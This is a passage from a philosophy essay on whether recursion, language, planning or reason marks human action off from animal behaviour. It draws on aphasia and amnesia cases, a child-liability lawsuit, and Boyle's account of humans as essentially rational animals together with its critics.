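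Lind and Jon-And describe a chain that is harder to rule out, in which each action changes what a chimpanzee sees, and what it sees prompts the next action. In their account of nut cracking, the chimpanzee sees a nut and picks it up, sees the nut in its hand and puts it on a stone, and so on. In one study, young chimpanzees took nearly four years to put these steps together, which fits gradual learning of this kind.

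This sort of chain can skip steps. A chimpanzee that finds a hole in a termite mound sees what it would normally see after making one, so it can go straight to the next step. Such a chain may also explain how an early action predicts a later one, because the chimpanzee may still be holding a tool it picked up at the start. Similarly, the woman could return from the phone, see the ground coffee in the machine and reach for the switch.

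Her behaviour is harder to explain if the earlier step has left no visible trace. If she stirred sugar into her cup before the phone rang, she has to remember doing so, because the coffee looks the same either way. Researchers could test chimpanzees similarly by interrupting them after a step whose result they can't see. If the chimpanzees carried on correctly, they could not be relying on the sight of their work. They might still have remembered only their last action, so it would help to interrupt them just after an action that occurs in two different tasks.

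### Whether human action needs recursion

People often put one goal inside another, as with the man at Anscombe's pump or the woman planning her trip to Edinburgh. Recursion is a natural way to describe this structure.

But people don't need unlimited nesting to do any of this. The plan to visit Edinburgh may have four or five levels, so a creature limited to five could still carry it out. Unlimited nesting is the part of recursion that animals have most clearly failed to show, but it makes the least difference to what people do. Bounded hierarchy matters more, but chimpanzees may have some of that too.

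Many human actions need very little recursive grammar or nesting of goals. Someone who catches a falling cup has one goal and reaches it in one step. A two-year-old who carries her shoes to the door to go out has one goal inside another, but so, it seems, does a chimpanzee that picks up a stick to fish for termites. Some people with aphasia lose much of their grammar but still act for reasons.

Some languages may have no recursive sentences. The linguist Daniel Everett has argued that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, strictly limits how much a sentence can contain. *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* says that almost all languages have recursion, but that whether every language does is still disputed. Watumull and colleagues reply that Pirahã speakers have the capacity for recursion whether or not their sentences use it, just as people can learn to count even if their language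 has few number words. Whoever is right, Pirahã speakers make plans, keep promises and blame each other, so if their sentences do lack recursion, people can do these things without recursive sentences.

A defender could say that recursion matters more in thought than in speech. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) find it in visual cognition, for example, and conclude that it cannot be the only thing that gave people language. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch suggest that some animals may have recursion for a single purpose, such as finding their way, and that human beings became able to apply it to almost anything. This resembles Hurley's idea that animals live on islands of rationality, and the wider use of recursion might be why people can make such varied plans and explain them to each other. It would explain the range of human action better than it explains how any one action differs from an animal's.

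Davidson's concept of belief and Korsgaard's self-government require one thought to be about another, but one level is enough. To hold back from hitting the stranger, the woman in the park has to think about her own anger, but she doesn't have to think about that thought or be able to add further levels indefinitely.

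## Human beings who lack one of the capacities

A criterion for human action has to fit human agents too, and each of the four proposals seems not to fit some people, or most people at some moments. For example, a stroke could leave the woman travelling to Edinburgh unable to tell her sister when she will arrive. If she could still catch the right train because she wanted to see her sister, she would be acting for a reason without language.

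Human beings who lack one of the capacities fail to fit the criteria in different ways. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle contrasts someone who could learn to read and write with someone who has learned but isn't reading at the moment. An unused capacity is a problem only for a criterion meant to apply to every act, not for one that applies to agents. A child who hasn't yet developed the capacity is a harder case, because she already does things. The hardest cases are people who have permanently lost the capacity, or could never have acquired it, and who still act.

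### Reasoning without language

In 2000 the speech scientist Rosemary Varley and the psychologist Michael Siegal described S.A., a man with severe aphasia. He understood many single words but almost no grammar, and he could not put together a sentence. He still did well on tests of reasoning about causes, and he could indicate what a person who had not looked inside a misleading container would think it held. The container test requires the concept of belief in its most demanding sense, which S.A. had therefore kept.

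Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, tested three men who had trouble with sentences like "the lion chased the man", where only the word order shows who did the chasing. The men could still tell 5 − 10 from 10 − 5, and could solve sums such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where the brackets determine what to work out first. They had lost most of their grammar but could still handle one structure nested inside another.

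*Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016) reviews research on global aphasia, which leaves a person almost unable to produce or understand language. People with this condition can add and subtract, solve logic problems, find their way around and think about what someone else is thinking. Brain scans of healthy adults also show that the brain's language areas respond strongly when people understand a sentence, but not when they do arithmetic, keep information in mind or hold back an automatic response. Planning draws on the last two of these abilities.

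Language does seem to help with some kinds of thinking. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005) asked stroke patients to sort cards by a rule that changed without warning, and patients with worse language tended to do worse. A stroke often damages neighbouring parts of the brain too, so this result alone is weak evidence that the language loss caused the difficulty. But healthy adults also did worse when they had to keep repeating a sound, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. Inner speech probably helps with a task like this without being necessary for it.

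If thinking were the pretended conversation that Stoecker describes, global aphasia should end most of it. Stoecker could reply that S.A. had spent most of his life talking, and that this training had a lasting effect. The reply is reasonable, because aphasia in adults shows only that people can go on reasoning after losing language. They may still need language to learn to reason. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found some support for this among deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up while a new sign language was developing. The older signers had few signs for thinking or knowing, and did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and their scores had improved.

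The older signers had clearly acted intentionally before then. If language matters only because S.A. once learned to reason through it, then the reasoning he kept explains his behaviour now. He has lost the capacity for language, not merely stopped using it, and he remains an agent. This is strong evidence against the claim that each individual agent needs language, but weaker evidence against the claim that human agency could not have developed without it.

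### Deciding without a tomorrow to imagine

Kent Cochrane, a Canadian whom researchers called K.C., suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age thirty. Afterwards he could not recall any event from his life, and he soon forgot anything new that happened. His intelligence and general knowledge were largely intact, and he could still play chess, card games and the organ. When Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know and described his mind as blank.

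K.C. seems to lack mental time travel. To test whether he therefore cared only about the present, Donna Kwan, the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues (2012) asked him to choose between smaller hypothetical sums of money now and larger ones later. Most people value money less the longer they have to wait for it, and K.C. did so at a rate within the normal range, and as consistently as other people did. But he could not imagine what he would do with the money, or explain why he sometimes preferred to wait. *Individuals with Episodic Amnesia Are Not Stuck in Time* (Craver and colleagues, 2014) draws the wider conclusion stated in its title.

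K.C. did better on these experiments, which concern foresight, than his answer to Tulving would suggest, but he would still have trouble with commitment. If he decided on Monday to visit his sister on Friday, he would have forgotten the decision by Tuesday, so it could not lead him to turn down a dinner on Friday. He could write the visit in a diary, as people with amnesia often do, and the entry might then function partly as an intention by ruling out the dinner. But he would be taking his own earlier decision on trust, much as he might follow a note from his mother.

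K.C. had largely lost the capacity to commit himself to anything days ahead, at least without help. He could still do so over a few minutes, since a chess player who moves a knight to attack a rook has to remember what he is doing. A defender of Bratman's criterion could therefore say that K.C. was still a planning agent with a very short horizon. This would count his behaviour as human action, but it might also count that of a chimpanzee that can stick to a course of action for as long. The defender could instead say that K.C. was not a planning agent. Bratman can accept this, because he treats planning as central to one kind of human agency, but then planning is not what makes a chess move a human action.

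### A five-year-old and a garden chair

In 1951 Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down. She fell, broke her hip and sued him. The Supreme Court of Washington State ruled in 1955 that he would be liable for battery if he had known with substantial certainty that she was going to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge then found that he had known, and awarded her $11,000.

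The judges thought that a child of five could know perfectly well what he was doing, but they were deciding who should pay for an injury, not whether Brian was a criminal. Under traditional English common law, a child under seven could not commit a crime. Between seven and fourteen, a child was presumed incapable of crime unless the prosecution proved that he knew his act was seriously wrong, and not just naughty. Parliament abolished that presumption for England and Wales in 1998, and children there are now criminally responsible from the age of ten, compared with fourteen in Germany. English children presumably don't come to understand right and wrong four years sooner than German ones, so these ages partly reflect views about what courts and prisons do to children.

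Parents hold children responsible for some of what they do from an early age. They tell a three-year-old off for hitting her brother, partly because she may have understood that she shouldn't and partly so that she will understand next time. Strawson thought that people bringing up young children can't adopt either the objective attitude or the ordinary one in its pure form, and have to keep moving between the two.

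A young child has not yet developed the understanding that blame presupposes, but when she carries her shoes to the door, her behaviour looks much more like what her parents do than like a cat's hunting, partly because she answers questions about it. Anyone who thinks culpability distinguishes human action, and so denies that her behaviour is human action yet, has to say what it is instead. They may reply that she will acquire the understanding if all goes well, but an ability she will have in five years cannot explain why she carries her shoes to the door today.

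### Scratching and fidgeting

Absent-minded movements raise a smaller problem, because the person making them usually has every capacity on the list. If a man scratches his ear while reading a newspaper and his wife asks why, he may say he wasn't aware he was doing it. By Anscombe's test the scratching is then not intentional, although it is still something he did.

Steward compares such movements to those of Frankfurt's spider, and thinks the agent need not even want to make them. She infers that an agent can control its body without a mental state being directly involved each time. This is a problem for the standard causal theory, which identifies an intentional action by the mental states that cause it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A causal theorist might reply that an itch is a mental state and that the man did want to relieve it, even if he wasn't paying attention. This reply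 is less plausible for someone twisting her ring during a lecture.

A man who scratches his ear absent-mindedly has the capacity to act intentionally but isn't using it. He can stop as soon as his wife mentions the scratching, or decide to carry on because his ear itches, and then he is scratching intentionally. So fidgeting shows only that an act-by-act criterion would class his scratching with a dog's, not that some people lack the capacity.

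### Boyle on rational kinds

Unlike these people, some human beings lack reason altogether or nearly so, including newborn babies and people with the most severe brain damage. The Aristotelian reply to such cases is that rationality belongs to the human kind, not to each individual. Matthew Boyle defends this view in *Essentially Rational Animals* (also published in Portuguese as *Animais essencialmente racionais*, 2016).

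Boyle begins with what it is to be a certain kind of thing. A man may become a father or serve for a while as a naval officer, but he has been a human being for as long as he has existed, and he cannot stop being one without ceasing to exist. "Human being" therefore describes what he most basically is, and everything else true of him depends on it. In the tradition Boyle finds in Aristotle and Aquinas, the definition of a human being includes being a rational animal.

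Boyle doubts that Aristotle ever gave "rational animal" as the full definition of a human being, and points out that other species might be rational animals too. Reason could then be essential to human beings without being unique to them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a criterion in the sense used here. If chimpanzees turned out to reflect on their reasons, Boyle could keep everything he says about people.

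Kant left room for individuals who fall short of rationality. He wrote that a human being is an animal with the capacity for reason who can make himself into a rational animal. McLear (2022) starts from this remark in *Rationality* and concludes that being rational at a particular time is different from having the capacity to become rational, which is part of normal human development. The two-year-old with her shoes has that capacity.

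Thinking in terms of kinds also makes sense of the word "lack". K.C. had lost a capacity, and the people around him had reason to try to make up for it with diaries and reminders. But a chimpanzee that cannot tell anyone its plans for tomorrow isn't injured. To explain this difference, we need some idea of how a human life normally goes, which a list of what each individual can currently do would not give us.

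### What the kind leaves unexplained

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, criticises a moral argument of the same form. Some philosophers hold that every human being has a higher moral status than any animal because it is human nature to have certain mental capacities. They include even a baby born without cerebral hemispheres, because they say the baby shares that nature. McMahan replies that if an individual can belong to a kind without having a certain feature, that feature isn't part of the individual's nature just because most other members of the kind have it.

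He illustrates this with original sin. Suppose that every human being is born sinful and deserves Hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God made one woman without sin. She has never heard of Jesus. If the nature of her kind settled how she should be treated, God ought to send her to Hell with the rest. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by whether she herself was sinful.

McMahan is writing about how we may treat individuals, but a similar objection applies to explaining what they do. If an old man with advanced dementia pushes away a spoon, he may do it because he is full or because the soup is too hot. Saying that he belongs to a species whose members can weigh up reasons for eating adds nothing to the explanation.

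Boyle's partial answer is that reason is part of what human beings are, even if it never develops in some of them, and not merely a common trait like brown eyes. McMahan would ask why something that did not develop in this individual counts as part of what he is. Even if Boyle can answer him, facts about how the old man should have developed, or once was, cannot explain why he pushed the spoon away, because they describe only what he lacks. The appeal to kinds can protect a definition of the human species from counterexamples, but it does so by giving up the claim that reason explains every human being's actions.

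### Reason as an addition or a transformation

Boyle also argues that in people whose reason is working, reason transforms their other powers, such as perceiving and wanting. In a phrase that McLear quotes, reason is "their distinctive manner of having powers" rather than one more power. On this transformative account, the fear of the furious woman in the park is itself different from the bear's. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls the alternative additive. An additive account explains perceiving and wanting without mentioning reasons, then brings in reason as a separate power that monitors and regulates them. On such an account, the woman shares the bear's fear and anger but can also examine these feelings and sometimes overrule them.

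He has two main objections to the additive view, both modelled on familiar objections to Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances:

- **The interaction problem.** If wanting to hit the man has nothing to do with reasons, it is hard to see how a judgement about reasons could affect it in the right way. The judgement might suppress the desire, as a sedative would, but the woman seems to do more than that when she sees that the man has let go of her son and that her anger no longer has much to be angry about.
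- **The unity problem.** If the part of her that reasons oversees a frightened animal, it isn't clear why she should call that animal "I" and not "it".

An additive theorist could answer the first by allowing that fear already responds to signs of danger in both people and bears, so a judgement has an existing response to influence. The second is harder to answer. People sometimes speak of their cravings as if they belonged to somebody else, but a doctor would be concerned about a woman who spoke of all her wants and perceptions that way.

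On the transformative view, Boyle thinks we can also say that people and animals both act, each in their own manner. Many philosophers have assumed that we must either give one account of action that covers both or say that animals don't literally act. The view also explains what a difference in kind would be, as Keil asked. For Boyle, such a difference affects the way a creature has all its main mental powers. He agrees that drawing a line is not enough, since we could call everyone over six feet "tall" and everyone else "short". A sharp break is not enough either, since there is one between steam engines and internal combustion engines.

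Some defenders of transformative rationality may count too many capacities as rational. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, notes that they count a capacity as rational if we can ask "Why?" about some exercises of it. We can ask why someone walked across a room or deliberately held their breath, so walking and breathing would be rational capacities. Since these philosophers also hold that science cannot completely explain rational capacities, physiology could not fully explain how people breathe. Hegarty argues that the obvious ways of limiting the claim are either circular or inconsistent with the rest of the theory.

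At the other extreme, Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, uses Boyle's distinction to criticise researchers who emphasise the role of the body in thought. They tend to treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of bodily skill, which Ward finds as unsatisfactory as Boyle does. This view fits a carpenter poorly, because her knowledge of wood has done a great deal to shape her manual skill.

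McLear proposes an intermediate view, on which humans and apes may have the same capacity to want, but reason changes when that capacity operates and what the resulting desires are about. He compares this to putting a crystal glass in bubble wrap, which makes the glass much less likely to shatter when knocked but leaves it just as fragile. The stronger transformative view holds that reason changes what perceiving and wanting are, so there is no single sense in which a woman and an ape both want the fruit on a tree.

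The scratching man fits the moderate view fairly well. His itch and the movement that relieves it look much like a dog's. But he would probably not scratch during a funeral, and he might be embarrassed if he caught himself doing it. His ability to think about what is appropriate affects when he scratches without changing what kind of movement scratching is. A defender of the stronger view could say that the movement of a creature that can be embarrassed is already of a different kind, but it is hard to say what this would add.

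### How a child gets from one to the other

Jerry Fodor doubted that there are two fundamentally different kinds of mind because later species evolved from earlier ones and babies turn into adults, so neither gap can be uncrossable. As Boyle says, this objection assumes that we already know what a difference in kind is supposed to be. The objection also proves little if it only means that the change is gradual, as Keil showed with the comparison to baldness.

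A more specific difficulty is explaining what a child carries over into adulthood. At eighteen months a girl wants juice and reaches for it. At four she wants juice, remembers that her brother hasn't had any, and asks whether there is enough for both of them. The additive view can easily describe this change, because she still wants juice and has learned to think about whether to take it. On the stronger transformative view, if she was not yet a rational creature at eighteen months, her wanting then was a different kind of state from her wanting at four. This makes it puzzling how her parents managed to teach her to share by appealing to wants she already had.

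Boyle might say that the child was a rational creature all along, and that even at eighteen months her wants were those of a creature developing towards giving reasons. Tomasello's evidence that human development differs from that of apes within the first year or so makes this more plausible than it sounds. But the claim concerns where her development is heading. At eighteen months she may still reach for the cup in much the way an ape would, and if so, something has to change afterwards.

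Boyle's later work seems to make room for such a change. According to Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle now treats a basic kind of self-awareness as part of having a human mind, and the capacity to reflect as a further accomplishment. A toddler could then have basic self-awareness without the capacity to reflect. This is roughly the position of a child who knows that she wants juice but has never wondered whether she should. Roessler calls this an additive element in a transformative theory and questions whether the two fit together. It seems hard to describe how children grow up without some addition of this sort.
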